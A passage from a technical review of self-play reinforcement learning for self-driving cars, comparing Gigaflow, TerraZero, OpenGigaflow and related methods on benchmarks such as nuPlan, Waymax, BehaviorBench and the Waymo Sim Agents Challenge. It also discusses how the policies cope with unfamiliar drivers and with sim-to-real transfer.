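| 5 billion | 1.1 hours | Cars start to merge, though those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | 2.3 hours | Cars in the leftmost lane sometimes merge |
| 100 billion | 23 hours | Every car gets through, with no incidents |

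In a harder test, three streams of traffic merge into one without traffic lights. Early versions could make only the right turn. Later versions could also make unprotected left turns and U-turns, but all cars got through reliably only after a trillion steps.

Bouton and colleagues' car learned to merge from three million examples, about 30,000 times fewer than Gigaflow's agents needed to learn the lane closure. Their car followed a fixed path, had seven actions and practiced a single merge among drivers whose policies never changed. Gigaflow's agents started out unable to steer and spent only a small part of their time in situations like a lane closure, while the cars they had to merge with were also learning. The order in which the skills appeared reflects this, because a car can't learn to merge into a line of traffic until the other cars have learned to form one.

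One policy drove every car in these tests, so the table shows how long it took to learn to merge with copies of itself. This is a prerequisite for merging with people but a much easier task.

Standard benchmarks do not measure all of this progress. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mark a point in training where the score on each benchmark stops rising. Ordinary val14 scenes rarely require a car to push through three streams of traffic.

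### Tests in simulators built by others

The team tested Gigaflow's finished policy zero-shot on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, and it beat the best previous result on all three. This is Gigaflow's strongest result, because the earlier leaders had each been trained or hand-tuned for one benchmark, while this policy had never encountered the recorded maps, the labeling errors or the formulas that control the other cars.

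On nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the team traced most of them to faulty recordings or pedestrians who could not react. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team also assigned a cause to each of these.

| Cause, according to the team | Collisions in Waymax |
|---|---|
| An IDM car did something unavoidable, such as swerving into the host | 104 |
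| The scene began with the host already in a collision, usually with a pedestrian | 78 |
| The policy was at fault and could have avoided it | 5 |

Five in 44,097 is about one in 8,800. The developers judged their own policy, and "unavoidable" is open to interpretation, since a more defensive driver might have kept further away from an erratic car. But they published a video of every reported infraction, so others can check their judgments. The collisions that began before the policy had made a decision were almost certainly unavoidable.

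In CARLA, the team blames the simulator for 69% of infractions: 33% on gridlock among its own cars, 20% on pedestrians and cyclists who dart into the road, and 16% on imprecise checks at stop signs and red lights. The darting pedestrians are a weaker excuse than the other two, because real pedestrians also step into the road, although they usually react when a car swerves to avoid them.

### Seventeen and a half years between incidents

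The most quoted figure from the Gigaflow paper is that an agent drives 17.5 years, or over 3 million km, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give two human figures for reference: an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, and an estimate of one crash every 24,800 km for San Francisco. Side by side, these numbers make the policy look between four and 120 times safer than a person.

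The comparison doesn't hold, because the team measured the 17.5 years in traffic made entirely of Gigaflow agents. For this test they also reduced the random disturbances to vehicle motion, let the policy act more often, and set every agent's reward inputs to put safety first, so the traffic no longer included the drivers who ran red lights or drove against traffic during training.

Suppose two cars in conflict crash only if both drivers fail to react, and that their failures are independent. A careful driver fails once in 1,000 conflicts and an inattentive one fails once in 10. Two careful drivers then crash once in a million conflicts, while a careful driver and an inattentive one crash once in 10,000. The careful driver is equally good in both cases but crashes 100 times as often with the inattentive driver. Human crash statistics include many encounters between careful and inattentive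 drivers.

The copies also share their conventions. In the earlier merge game, two cars from the same training run always agreed on who went first, and two cars from different runs could crash every time. An agent in all-Gigaflow traffic never meets a driver from another run. (Identical drivers could also share a blind spot, which would push the incident rate up, but 3 million km between incidents suggests that this was rare.)

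The policy's results in Waymax give an idea of how much the traffic matters. Each of the 44,097 scenes covers less than 100 meters, so together they cover less than 4,410 km. The policy had five avoidable collisions in that distance, or at least one every 880 km. This isn't a real crash rate either, because the scenes include merges and unprotected turns rather than long quiet stretches, and faulty recordings or erratic cars contributed to the five collisions. Still, the two figures for the same system differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

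The 17.5 years are good evidence that Gigaflow can keep simulated traffic running, which is how the paper presents them. Such traffic tends to jam or crash before long when every car decides for itself, so a simulator that can apparently keep a city moving for years is useful for training or testing other planners. The figure is weak evidence of the policy's own safety, just as a Go program's record against itself is weak evidence of its strength. OpenAI Five earned its standing by beating OG, and its games against its own copies would have shown little about how good it was.

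### TerraZero's generated hazards

Wu and colleagues designed TerraZero partly in response to what they saw as gaps in Gigaflow. Gigaflow's maps were variants of a few synthetic towns, and its worlds contained learning agents and immobile vehicles but no construction zones or jaywalkers. It used one model of vehicle motion for everything from pedestrians to trucks.

TerraZero trained its planner on real road geometry from about 262,000 nuPlan scenes in four cities, without using the recorded driving. The simulator places vehicles at random on the lanes, optionally more densely than in the recording, and gives each a goal further along the road. Episodes last 25.6 seconds, so the agents practice getting through a junction or past an obstacle rather than driving across town.

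The simulator then adds obstacles and road users that follow fixed rules. Besides the IDM and PDM-Closed-style cars, these include parked buses, cones that close a lane, construction workers, debris, and crashed cars in four arrangements, including a rear-end chain and a T-bone. Pedestrians cross alone, in groups, or in two groups walking toward each other, and some cross mid-block.

By default, the traffic light at each stop line cycles through its colors independently, with random timing, so two crossing streams can have a green light at once. Wu and colleagues include this for variety, but it should also teach a policy to check for crossing traffic before proceeding on green, which is useful on real roads.

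### Breaking the symmetry

The rule-based road users add variety, but they are also there because self-play with one shared network can get stuck in a symmetrical solution. Suppose two copies of the network reach a four-way junction at the same instant. Their observations are mirror images, so they go with the same probability. With the payoffs of the earlier merge game, the only stable probability is 2/13. Both cars then wait 72% of the time, and both go and crash 2.4% of the time. Each earns about 0.15 on average, a tenth of what it would earn if they took turns.

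TerraZero makes the copies less alike by randomizing their reward weights, as Gigaflow does, and by scaling each vehicle's throttle response, steering, acceleration limit and top speed to between half and one and a half times the normal value. Two cars at the junction then have different reasons to go first. Unlike the randomized copies, the rule-based cars do not learn, so if the policy drifted toward a convention that only its copies followed, it would keep encountering cars that did not follow it.

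Tang, Gigaflow and TerraZero chose the other drivers on the road differently. Tang used earlier versions of the policy, as OpenAI Five did in a fifth of its games. Gigaflow used the current policy with randomized priorities, and TerraZero added drivers from outside the training loop. Playing against old versions kept the Dota 2 policy from forgetting how to beat them, but in traffic an old version is mostly a worse driver, and a designer can produce bad driving more easily by changing a reward weight.

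### How TerraZero learns

TerraZero's policy has about 3.5 million parameters, fewer than Gigaflow's, and is trained with PPO on 16 GPUs. Like Gigaflow, TerraZero concentrates on informative moments, but it does so by sampling rather than filtering. It draws short driving segments with probability proportional to their total absolute advantage raised to the power 0.85, so a segment with ten times the total of another is drawn about seven times as often.

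Without correction, this sampling would train the policy as if emergencies were seven times as common as they are. Each sample therefore gets a smaller weight the more likely it was to be drawn. At the start of training, a segment sampled seven times as often counts about a fifth as much each time, so its overall influence is about 1.3 times what it would be under even sampling. By the end, the correction is almost complete. The policy learns from roughly the true mix of driving but gets a much more precise estimate of what to do in rare moments.

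### Scores on val14 and InterPlan

I would call TerraZero and Gigaflow tied on val14, where they scored 94.19 and 93.8. One failed scene out of 1,118 lowers the average by 0.09 points, so the gap amounts to about four failed scenes. TerraZero did slightly better on at-fault collisions, time to collision and comfort, and Gigaflow did slightly better on progress. Gigaflow had never trained on a nuPlan map, while TerraZero had trained only on nuPlan maps, among cars that follow the IDM, as val14's reactive cars do.

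InterPlan separates the planners much more. In the table, SPDM is a rule-based extension of PDM-Closed that considers more candidate paths.

| Planner | Main method | val14 | InterPlan, 80 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | Self-play | 94.19 | 70.87 |
| SPDM, 60 candidates | Rules | 91.60 | 63.66 |
| FlowDrive with PDM scoring | Imitation and rules | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| SPDM, 15 candidates | Rules | 92.28 | 42.00 |
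| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.13 | 42 |
| IDM | Rules | 77.33 | 31 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.73 | 25.8 |

TerraZero's lead over SPDM is equivalent to about six scenes in a set of only 80. On the larger set of 335 scenes, TerraZero scored 71.31, compared with 61.82 for Flow Planner, the best earlier learned planner on that set. That lead is equivalent to about 32 scenes and is less likely to be due to chance.

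Wu and colleagues emphasize that SPDM needs different settings for val14 and InterPlan, while a single trained TerraZero policy leads on both. This slightly overstates the contrast, since they also adjust TerraZero's reward and vehicle inputs for each benchmark. Those adjustments require no retraining, but neither does changing SPDM's number of candidates. Their conclusion still holds, because TerraZero beats the better SPDM setting on each benchmark.

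The TerraZero paper credits the generated hazards for the InterPlan result. InterPlan's eight kinds of scene include construction zones, accident sites and jaywalkers, and TerraZero had practiced these three. The paper notes that a language-model planner with 7 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as TerraZero, scored only 53. That comparison rules out size as the explanation. But the two planners differ in nearly everything else, so it is weaker evidence that the hazards helped than training the same policy without them would be. The result suggests that self-play handles rare situations well if someone has anticipated them and built them into the simulator.

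Real maps seem to matter less. In a separate experiment, the team trained five policies on different sources and tested each on Waymo's recordings and on four nuPlan cities, with all other traffic replayed. On a safety score from 0 to 1, the policies' averages ranged only from 0.722 to 0.740. The policy trained on five synthetic CARLA towns scored lowest, although others had trained on up to hundreds of thousands of real scenes. Policies trained only on right-hand traffic drove well in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Each combination of policy and test set had only about 100 scenes, so small differences mean little, but a large benefit from real maps would have shown up. This supports Gigaflow's choice of a few distorted synthetic maps, which Wu and colleagues had listed among its limitations.

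### An open version

Apple's researchers did not release Gigaflow's code, and neither TerraZero nor the smaller attempts before it gave outsiders a system of the same quality to work with. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released such a system, OpenGigaflow, in December 2026. *Announcing OpenGigaflow* provides the simulator, the training code and trained policies. The team comes from the car-parts maker Valeo, the research group KE:SAI and New York University, and includes the lead developers of V-Max and CaRL. One member, Eugene Vinitsky, also worked on Gigaflow, so the reproduction isn't fully independent.

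OpenGigaflow's main advance is efficiency. It runs the original training recipe on one GPU instead of eight. On eight recent GPUs, it processes 10.5 million agent steps per second. At that rate, a trillion steps would take about 26 hours.

Speeds like these are hard to compare between systems. TerraZero runs 2.8 million steps per second on eight GPUs and Gigaflow runs 1.2 million, but a TerraZero step covers 0.1 seconds of driving and a Gigaflow step covers 0.3. Gigaflow therefore simulates more driving per second, about 360,000 times real time against 280,000. Wu and colleagues also list Gigaflow at 530,000 steps per second, less than half the rate implied by Gigaflow's own figures. OpenGigaflow's result comes from a newer generation of GPU than the A100s that Gigaflow used.

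Charraut and colleagues report that their policies match the benchmark performance of Gigaflow, TerraZero and DriveZero, which would mean a score of about 94 on val14. In *DriveZero*, Wang (2026) reports an average of 93.57 over three nuPlan test sets, using a search over actions at test time. Elsewhere in the announcement, the OpenGigaflow team describes its results as "near" the state of the art, which is probably the safer claim.

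OpenGigaflow trained its policies only on CARLA maps, so it used neither recorded human driving nor the real road geometry that TerraZero used. It simulates how vehicles behave but not what their cameras would record. If it does match TerraZero, that is further evidence that TerraZero did not need real maps. Its greater value may be that any laboratory with one good GPU can now run the missing experiments, such as removing the reckless drivers or the hazards from training and measuring the effect.

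### Better neighbors make an easier game

Self-play in fast simulators let driving researchers collect experience easily and let their policies fail without causing harm, as was already possible in training AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five. Gigaflow did this on a single machine.

Large-scale self-play also brought back the automatic curriculum, though only in part. Wu and colleagues describe it as one would for Go, with traffic producing harder interactions as it becomes more competent. This is true at first, since a lane closure teaches merging only once the other cars can hold a lane. But unlike a stronger Go opponent, which always makes the game harder, a more competent driver in the next lane usually makes the trip easier by keeping a steady speed, leaving room and not running the light. In a population that goes 3 million km between incidents, an agent would almost never practice recovering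 from someone else's mistake.

Designers therefore have to add difficult situations by hand. Gigaflow uses reward weights that produce reckless driving and agents that brake for no reason, while TerraZero adds jaywalkers and crashed cars. Self-play in Go needed no such additions because every opponent was trying to win. The additions for driving are well chosen, and the InterPlan scores suggest that they work, but they are still guesses about how people misbehave on the road, which self-play was supposed to make unnecessary.

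## How self-play policies fare with unfamiliar drivers

If those guesses are wrong, a self-play policy will meet people who drive in ways it never encountered in training. It may also have learned conventions that only its copies follow, as did the two separately trained cars that crashed in the merging game. Researchers can test for both problems in simulation by training a policy in one kind of traffic and evaluating it in others.

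### Eight kinds of traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench, released in May 2026, around this test. They ranked Waymo's validation recordings by how much interaction they contained and kept the top 1,000. A scene ranked higher if many recorded paths crossed the host's path, if the host came within three seconds of a collision, or if it had many neighbors within 40 meters. They halved the score of any scene that required no turn or lane change. They also drew 1,000 scenes at random for comparison.

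A planner gets zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100, with 50% of the weight on staying aligned with the lane, 30% on staying centered and 20% on comfort.

The same scenes run with eight kinds of traffic. Four are IDM cars, cars driven by the learned traffic model SMART, replays of human drivers, and copies of a PPO policy trained by self-play. The other four come from one network with randomized rewards: aggressive drivers, normal drivers, cautious drivers, and a mixture of all three. The table shows average scores on the interactive scenes with five of the eight kinds of traffic.

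| Planner being tested | Self-play PPO cars | SMART cars | IDM cars | Cautious cars | Replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play PPO | 59.45 | 47.23 | 45.08 | 40.14 | 37.07 |
| PDM-Closed | 29.23 | 30.44 | 24.11 | 8.42 | 20.68 |
| IDM | 20.61 | 15.74 | 15.11 | 5.36 | 12.17 |
| PDM+PPO hybrid | 73.98 | 62.90 | 57.10 | 39.10 | 52.37 |

The self-play policy scored 59.45 among other self-play cars, 45.08 among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and 37.07 among cars replaying recorded human driving. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it overfitted to its training partners.

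The scores alone are limited evidence that the PPO policy overfit to its training partners. It scored 38% lower in replayed human traffic than in self-play traffic, but PDM-Closed scored 29% lower and the plain IDM 41% lower, and neither has training partners to overfit to. Much of the drop could therefore come from replayed traffic being harder for all three.

In self-play traffic, the policy's at-fault collision rate was close to zero throughout training. Among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the rate was about ten times higher and did not improve steadily over 100 billion steps. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane position widened the gap.

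The score among replayed humans is also a poor estimate of how the policy would do among real drivers, who would react to it. BehaviorBench doesn't simulate traffic lights yet, so the host can't observe the lights that the recorded drivers obeyed. At a junction, it can meet a car that is crossing on a green light and won't slow down. On a real road, the host would know about the light, and the other driver would probably react.

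### A hybrid planner, and the case against val14

In PDM+PPO, the hybrid in the table, PDM-Closed proposes its usual 15 plans at each step and scores them. If every plan scores zero, because it ends in a crash, leaves the road or makes no progress, the hybrid switches to the PPO policy. The hybrid then takes the few actions that the policy rates highest, simulates each for one second assuming that other cars keep their speed and direction, and picks the one with the best benchmark score.

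This planner outscored both of its parts, the PPO policy and PDM-Closed, in seven of the eight kinds of traffic. In cautious traffic, the PPO policy alone scored about a point higher. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so it gets stuck behind hesitant cars, and the PPO policy takes risks that PDM-Closed would reject.

Distelzweig and colleagues also argue that val14 is too easy to reveal such differences, because PDM-Closed's rules nearly solve it. Their results support this. PDM-Closed scored 92.13 on val14, compared with 67.24 for the self-play policy, but on the interactive scenes, also among IDM cars, it scored 24 and the policy scored 45.

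The PPO policy showed real faults on Val14, where it scored 39 for comfort and 63 for time to collision. PDM-Closed also led on BehaviorBench's random scenes with IDM cars, by 64 to 58, so Val14 is a reasonable test of routine driving. On InterPlan, the hybrid scored 43, barely above either of its parts and far below TerraZero's 71.

### What Gigaflow and TerraZero have shown

Gigaflow's zero-shot results seem to contradict BehaviorBench. The abstract by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues misleadingly describes tests on recorded scenarios "amidst human drivers". The other cars in the nuPlan and Waymax tests were controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), not by recorded drivers.

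The tests are still relevant to unfamiliar drivers because Gigaflow had never trained with IDM cars. By the team's own count, it caused five avoidable collisions in more than 44,000 Waymax scenes. TerraZero's results are weaker evidence because it trained with IDM cars before being tested on val14. Wu and colleagues quote other planners' results on BehaviorBench but did not run TerraZero on it.

Gigaflow handled the kind of traffic that the BehaviorBench policy struggled with. Gigaflow was trained with randomized rewards and for ten times as many steps, and either might explain the difference.

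### Varied rewards, mixed traffic or more training

The best evidence on randomized rewards comes from *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Before trying their own method, the researchers trained a reward-conditioned policy by self-play for 100 billion steps, following the BehaviorBench recipe. They then tested it in the same eight kinds of traffic.

| Traffic | Fixed, simple reward | Randomized rewards |
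|---|---|---|
| Self-play PPO cars | 59.45 | 66.84 |
| SMART cars | 47.23 | 59.00 |
| IDM cars | 45.08 | 48.95 |
| Replayed humans | 37.07 | 55.68 |

When the other drivers changed from PPO cars to replayed humans, the policy with randomized rewards lost 17% of its score and the simpler policy lost 38%. When they changed from PPO cars to IDM cars, the losses were 27% and 24%. Randomized rewards seem to have helped a great deal with replayed humans but hardly at all with IDM cars. The comparison is confounded, because the randomized reward also has terms for comfort and lane position, which the benchmark scores directly.

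More training does not seem to be enough either. When Wei and colleagues continued ordinary self-play for another billion steps, the average over all eight kinds of traffic rose only from 58.53 to 58.69. But those steps added only 1% more experience, and Gigaflow's run was ten times as long as theirs.

In Sisask and colleagues' attempt to reproduce Gigaflow, a network trained on 630 simulated years of driving collided in 4.3% of Waymax scenes. A different network trained on 57 years collided in 2.2%, and Gigaflow, trained on about 9,500 years, collided in 0.4%. Network design evidently mattered as well as the amount of experience.

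Mixing different drivers into the traffic has helped less than one might expect. In one of Wei and colleagues' comparisons, earlier versions of the policy drove some of the cars, as in OpenAI Five's training, and the average was 58.68, no better than with ordinary self-play. Earlier versions probably drive much like the current one, which may explain the result.

For DriveZero, Wang compared training the host alone with self-play in the same simulator. In self-play, four IDM cars and up to ten copies of the policy drove around the host. Although self-play had twice as many training updates, it showed no consistent advantage across six closed-loop evaluations. TerraZero's traffic mixture is much richer, but its developers have not published a version trained without it.

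Four training runs could distinguish between these explanations. Each would train the same network for a trillion steps, with or without randomized rewards and with or without rule-based drivers. Versions saved at 100 billion steps would show the effect of scale. All the versions would be tested in BehaviorBench's eight kinds of traffic, and PDM-Closed would be tested in the same traffic to show how hard each kind is. At OpenGigaflow's speed, the training would take a little over four days on eight recent GPUs. Running OpenGigaflow's released policies through the benchmark first would take less compute.

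Even this would not include people who react to the policy's driving. That would require human drivers in the simulation, much as the Overcooked study had people play the game alongside its agents.

### Relying on other drivers to cooperate

Sisask and colleagues inspected their policy's failures by hand, and several seem to come from habits that work only when the other drivers are copies of the policy. On some CARLA routes, the policy pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a vehicle and met another car head-on. Both cars braked in time, but neither moved again. The car controlled by CARLA has no rule for giving way in such a standoff, and the policy had apparently not learned to either. In Waymax, 11% of the failures they examined began when the policy moved into another car's lane and that car hit it from the side or from behind.

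The policy decides whether to stop at a stop sign based on whether anyone is coming. In 62% of 117 violations, it had no one to yield to. In another 24%, it stopped for a vehicle but in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

The policy handled pedestrians less well. When one was waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 staged scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14%, drove across in front of them in 15%, and aimed for the space behind them in 71%. Aiming behind them worked because simulated pedestrians walk a fixed path at a fixed pace. A real pedestrian who noticed the car might stop or step back into that space.

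The policy turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 staged scenes without a hand-written rule for doing so. The road layout and the reward for following it were presumably enough to teach this. But who goes first at a crosswalk depends on what people expect of each other, which the policy could not learn from self-play.

### Scoring resemblance to human drivers

Another way to judge a policy is to compare its driving with recordings of people. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge does this for simulated traffic. Each entry receives the first 1.1 seconds of a recording and then controls up to 128 road users for the next eight seconds. It does this 32 times, and the runs may differ.

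The score measures how probable the recorded outcome was, given those 32 runs. If a real driver was doing 10.4 m/s at some moment and the simulated car was doing between 10 and 11 m/s in 8 of the runs, the estimated probability is roughly 8/32, or 0.25. If the simulated car was stationary in every run, the probability is close to zero. The challenge repeats this for acceleration, turning, distance to other road users, time to collision, collisions and position on the road. In the 2024 edition, interaction counts for 45% of the total, position on the road for 35% and motion for 20%.

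Gigaflow scored 0.62 in the 2023 edition and TerraZero 0.632, both without any human driving data. The recordings of real drivers score 0.722, which is the practical ceiling. A policy that keeps everyone stationary scores 0.501. It gets almost nothing for speed but nearly as much as the recordings for turning, since most cars go straight most of the time. Gigaflow's score is a little over halfway from the stationary policy's to the recordings', and TerraZero's is about 60% of the way. Both systems differ most from human drivers in speed, where they score about 0.26 and the recordings score 0.56.

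The same TerraZero recipe scores 0.740 for vehicles in the 2024 edition, which uses different scenes and a different formula. Scores from different editions can't be compared, and even papers that use the same edition often choose different scenes.

A high score also doesn't mean that a policy would be safe among people. Each entry drives every vehicle in the test itself, so it never meets a driver it does not control. Gigaflow's entry is a partial exception, because a scripted controller moved its pedestrians. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, SMART scored 0.720 for vehicles but had a collision rate of 0.170, against 0.006 for TerraZero.

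### Anchoring self-play to human driving

The most direct remedy for alien conventions is to penalize the policy for straying from human driving while it trains. Researchers first train a network by behavior cloning. They then freeze it and use it as an anchor during self-play, minimizing

L = L_PPO + λ E[ Σ τ(a | o) ln( τ(a | o) / π(a | o) ) ].

Here τ is the anchor, π is the policy, o is an observation the policy reached in self-play, and the sum runs over all actions a. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two networks give every action the same probability. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

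Suppose people in some situation brake 70% of the time and otherwise keep going. A policy that brakes half the time incurs a penalty of 0.08, and one that brakes 10% of the time incurs 1.03. The penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of braking approaches zero, so the policy can't easily drop an action that people often take. In the merging game, the convention that people don't use would incur a larger penalty, so training should settle on theirs more often.

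Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky applied this idea to driving in Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO), published in 2024. According to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, which they co-wrote, the simulator ran at only about 2,000 steps per second, which limited HR-PPO's training to 200 scenes and 140 million steps over five days.

*SPACeR* (2025) replaced the small anchor with a large traffic model in the style of SMART, trained on all of Waymo's recordings. Its policy trained for a billion steps among replayed pedestrians and cyclists. Wu and colleagues compare both systems with plain self-play in the 2024 Sim Agents Challenge. "Closest path" in the table is the average distance in meters between the recorded path and the nearest simulated one.

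| Method | Use of human recordings | Realism, vehicles | Closest path | Realism, pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play PPO | Starting positions and goals | 0.710 | 12.73 | 0.648 |
| HR-PPO | The same, plus a cloned anchor | 0.716 | 12.25 | 0.668 |
| SPACeR | The same, plus a large traffic model as anchor | 0.741 | 4.10 | 0.729 |
| TerraZero | Road maps only | 0.740 | 6.07 | 0.688 |

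HR-PPO improved only slightly on plain self-play, while SPACeR improved on it considerably. TerraZero matched SPACeR's realism for vehicles without a human reference, so a well-chosen reward and varied traffic can provide much of the same benefit. The human reference still made a clear difference for pedestrians and cyclists.

*Human-like autonomy* tested how much human data an anchor needs. The team calls its method "spiced" self-play. They kept their simple reward for reaching the goal safely and trained for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer GPU. They tested the policies on 10,000 new Waymo scenes with replayed traffic.

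| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART, imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data brought almost no further improvement. But the anchored policies left the road about twice as often, so the combined rate of at-fault collisions and road departures fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%.

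The collisions that remained with the anchor were much milder. Of 62 at-fault collisions, 2% (about one) changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, above which serious injury becomes much more likely, compared with 23% of 213 (about 50) without the anchor.

Part of the improvement comes from the anchored cars driving more slowly. The discount factor rewards a policy for arriving early, and the unanchored cars finished their scenes in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the anchored ones. The unanchored cars followed roughly the right path but were on average 13 meters ahead of or behind the recorded driver. The anchor reduced this error to under 6 meters.

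Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and stayed there with more data. SMART scored 0.755 but caused more collisions than the anchored policies. The anchor mainly has to show which of several workable driving styles people use, which explains why so little data is enough. It doesn't have to drive well, since the policies substantially outperformed the cloned networks they were anchored to.

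Testing among replayed cars makes some policies look safer than they are and others less safe. In the same paper, policies trained alone among replayed cars had at-fault collision rates of only 0.2 to 0.3% in that traffic, lower than any spiced policy's, but 0.8 to 1.2% among copies of themselves. Policies trained without self-play can therefore also overfit to their training traffic. On the 200 hardest scenes, the spiced policies' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8%, though some of those collisions were unavoidable because replayed cars cut in too late.

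### Retrying failures in another style

Wei and colleagues started with a reward-conditioned policy that caused a collision in only 3.8% of BehaviorBench's interactive tests but ran out of time in 23%, typically because it kept waiting for a gap. More self-play repeated the same hesitation, since a policy that always waits generates no examples of what happens when it goes.

After a failure, CounterPlay uses the value network to pick an earlier moment, then tries again from there in other styles. If the estimated value peaked at 0.8 shortly before the failure and was 0.2 at the end, the method restarts from the last saved state with a value of at least 0.5, the midpoint. It replays the original attempt and runs five retries, with reward settings that range from cautious to aggressive. The other cars react in each version, and all the versions share the same random draws, so luck accounts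 for less of the difference between them.

A retry counts only if the car reaches its goal safely without causing another vehicle to crash or leave the road. The method then reruns the winning retry with new random draws. About 41% of the searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of those succeeded a second time. Training then moves the policy's normal style toward what the successful retry did, using the same kind of KL penalty as the human anchors.

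This took a billion steps, 1% of the original training, and raised the average score from 58.53 to 66.61. The score rose in all eight kinds of traffic, from 48.95 to 59.73 among IDM cars and from 55.68 to 63.51 among replayed humans. CounterPlay fixed 46% of the timeouts, compared with 5% for continued self-play. Retries without a change of style raised the average only to 59.84, so most of the gain came from the search over styles.

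Much of CounterPlay's gain is possible without further training. When Wei and colleagues set the original policy's reward inputs to "aggressive", it scored 69.85, more than CounterPlay did in its normal style, but it caused collisions in 4.4% of tests, compared with 2.6% for CounterPlay. With both set to aggressive, CounterPlay scored 73.60 and caused collisions in 1.9%. CounterPlay's main contribution is therefore to make assertive driving safer.

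They also added a human anchor to the same policy for a billion steps. The average on the interactive scenes barely changed (58.69), and the score among replayed humans stayed at 55.69. On the random scenes, the average rose by three points. These results suggest that an anchor is less useful late in training, but they are a weak test of spiced self-play, which anchors the policy from the start, before its behavior has settled.

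CounterPlay runs all its retries among copies of the policy. A driving style that gets a copy to make room may not work on a human driver, and the method has no way to detect when it doesn't.

### Moving to a new city with only a map

Driving conventions also differ between places. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) adapted a policy from Boston to Singapore, where traffic keeps left, without recordings of Singapore drivers. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a policy cloned from 3,200 Boston scenes. It generates traffic on Singapore's lane maps, using only typical speed limits and traffic density, and continues training by self-play with a simple reward while keeping the policy close to the original Boston one.

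| Policy, tested in Singapore | Reached the goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned from Boston drivers | 42% | 0.68 |
| Cloned from 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |

The ranges cover versions saved at different points in training, and those that succeeded more often drove slightly less realistically. Self-play in Singapore without the Boston anchor succeeded almost every time but drove less like people. Self-play on Boston roads helped much less, so the improvement depended on training with the Singapore map. Adding real Singapore recordings to NOMAD's training improved the results only modestly.

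Most of NOMAD's gain came from learning the roads. The Boston policy failed in 58% of scenes and left the road in 36%. NOMAD left the road in under 1% of scenes and cut timeouts from about 20% to 6.5%. Collisions were a factor in only about 4% of scenes under the Boston policy.

TerraZero's policies, by contrast, drove no more realistically in Singapore when their training included the city's maps. They learned from random starts and a reward for following the lane, so they had no human habit of keeping right to unlearn. This suggests that NOMAD's map partly corrected a problem that cloning had introduced.

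In NOMAD's main tests, the adapted policy drove every vehicle, so the tests included no drivers with Singapore habits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map captures little of a city's driving culture. The policy can learn from the map which side to drive on and where the lanes go, but it still learns from Boston drivers and copies of itself when another driver will make room.

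## From simulated traffic to cameras and public roads

A policy can learn the roads of a new city from a lane map, but NOMAD's policy, like most of those described so far, still received the exact position of every nearby vehicle from a simulator. A real car's software must work out what is on the road from cameras and sometimes lidar. Researchers use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the differences that make a trained policy perform worse outside simulation.

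### Where the gap comes from

A simulator gives the policy the exact speed of a car 50 meters ahead. Suppose software on a real car estimates the distance from camera images with a typical error of 3%, or 1.5 meters. If the errors in two images are independent, a speed computed from images 0.1 seconds apart has a typical error of 21 m/s, too large to be useful. With images a second apart, the error falls to about 2 m/s, but the estimate is half a second out of date. Real systems do better because errors in successive images tend to be similar and partly cancel. Still, a policy trained on exact speeds has never had to act on noisy or late estimates.

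A real car also responds differently from a simulated one. Many simulators move the host with a kinematic bicycle model, in which the heading changes at the rate v tan(δ)/L, where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and L the distance between the axles. The model assumes that the tires never slip and the steering is exact. At 15 m/s with L = 2.8 m, a one-degree steering error turns the car about 5 degrees in a second and moves it 0.7 meters sideways. A policy can correct for this as it drives if it has practiced with imperfect steering, which is one reason Gigaflow and TerraZero randomize how vehicles respond to their controls.

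Computation also takes time. If the wheels respond 0.2 seconds after the camera takes an image, a car moving at 15 m/s travels three meters in between. Simulators usually wait for the policy to choose an action before they move anything.

The last source is what the simulator leaves out. In *TerraTransfer*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on traffic made of plain boxes. They list brake lights and hand signals among the cues it misses, so more practice in such a simulator could not teach a policy that a police officer's raised hand means stop.

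### Gigapixel's teacher and student

The direct solution would be to run self-play on camera images, but the compute required is an obstacle, because networks that drive from images are large and RL needs billions of steps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, a June 2026 paper by researchers in Montreal and New York, gets around this with a teacher and a student, trained in three stages. Its simulator, Gigapixel, draws simple camera views in which cars are boxes, lanes are flat strips and traffic lights are small spheres. It renders these roughly a thousand times faster than a photorealistic simulator does at the same resolution.

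1. A teacher with 2.7 million parameters learns by self-play with PPO for 25 billion steps. It receives exact positions and follows a version of Gigaflow's recipe, including the randomized reward weights.
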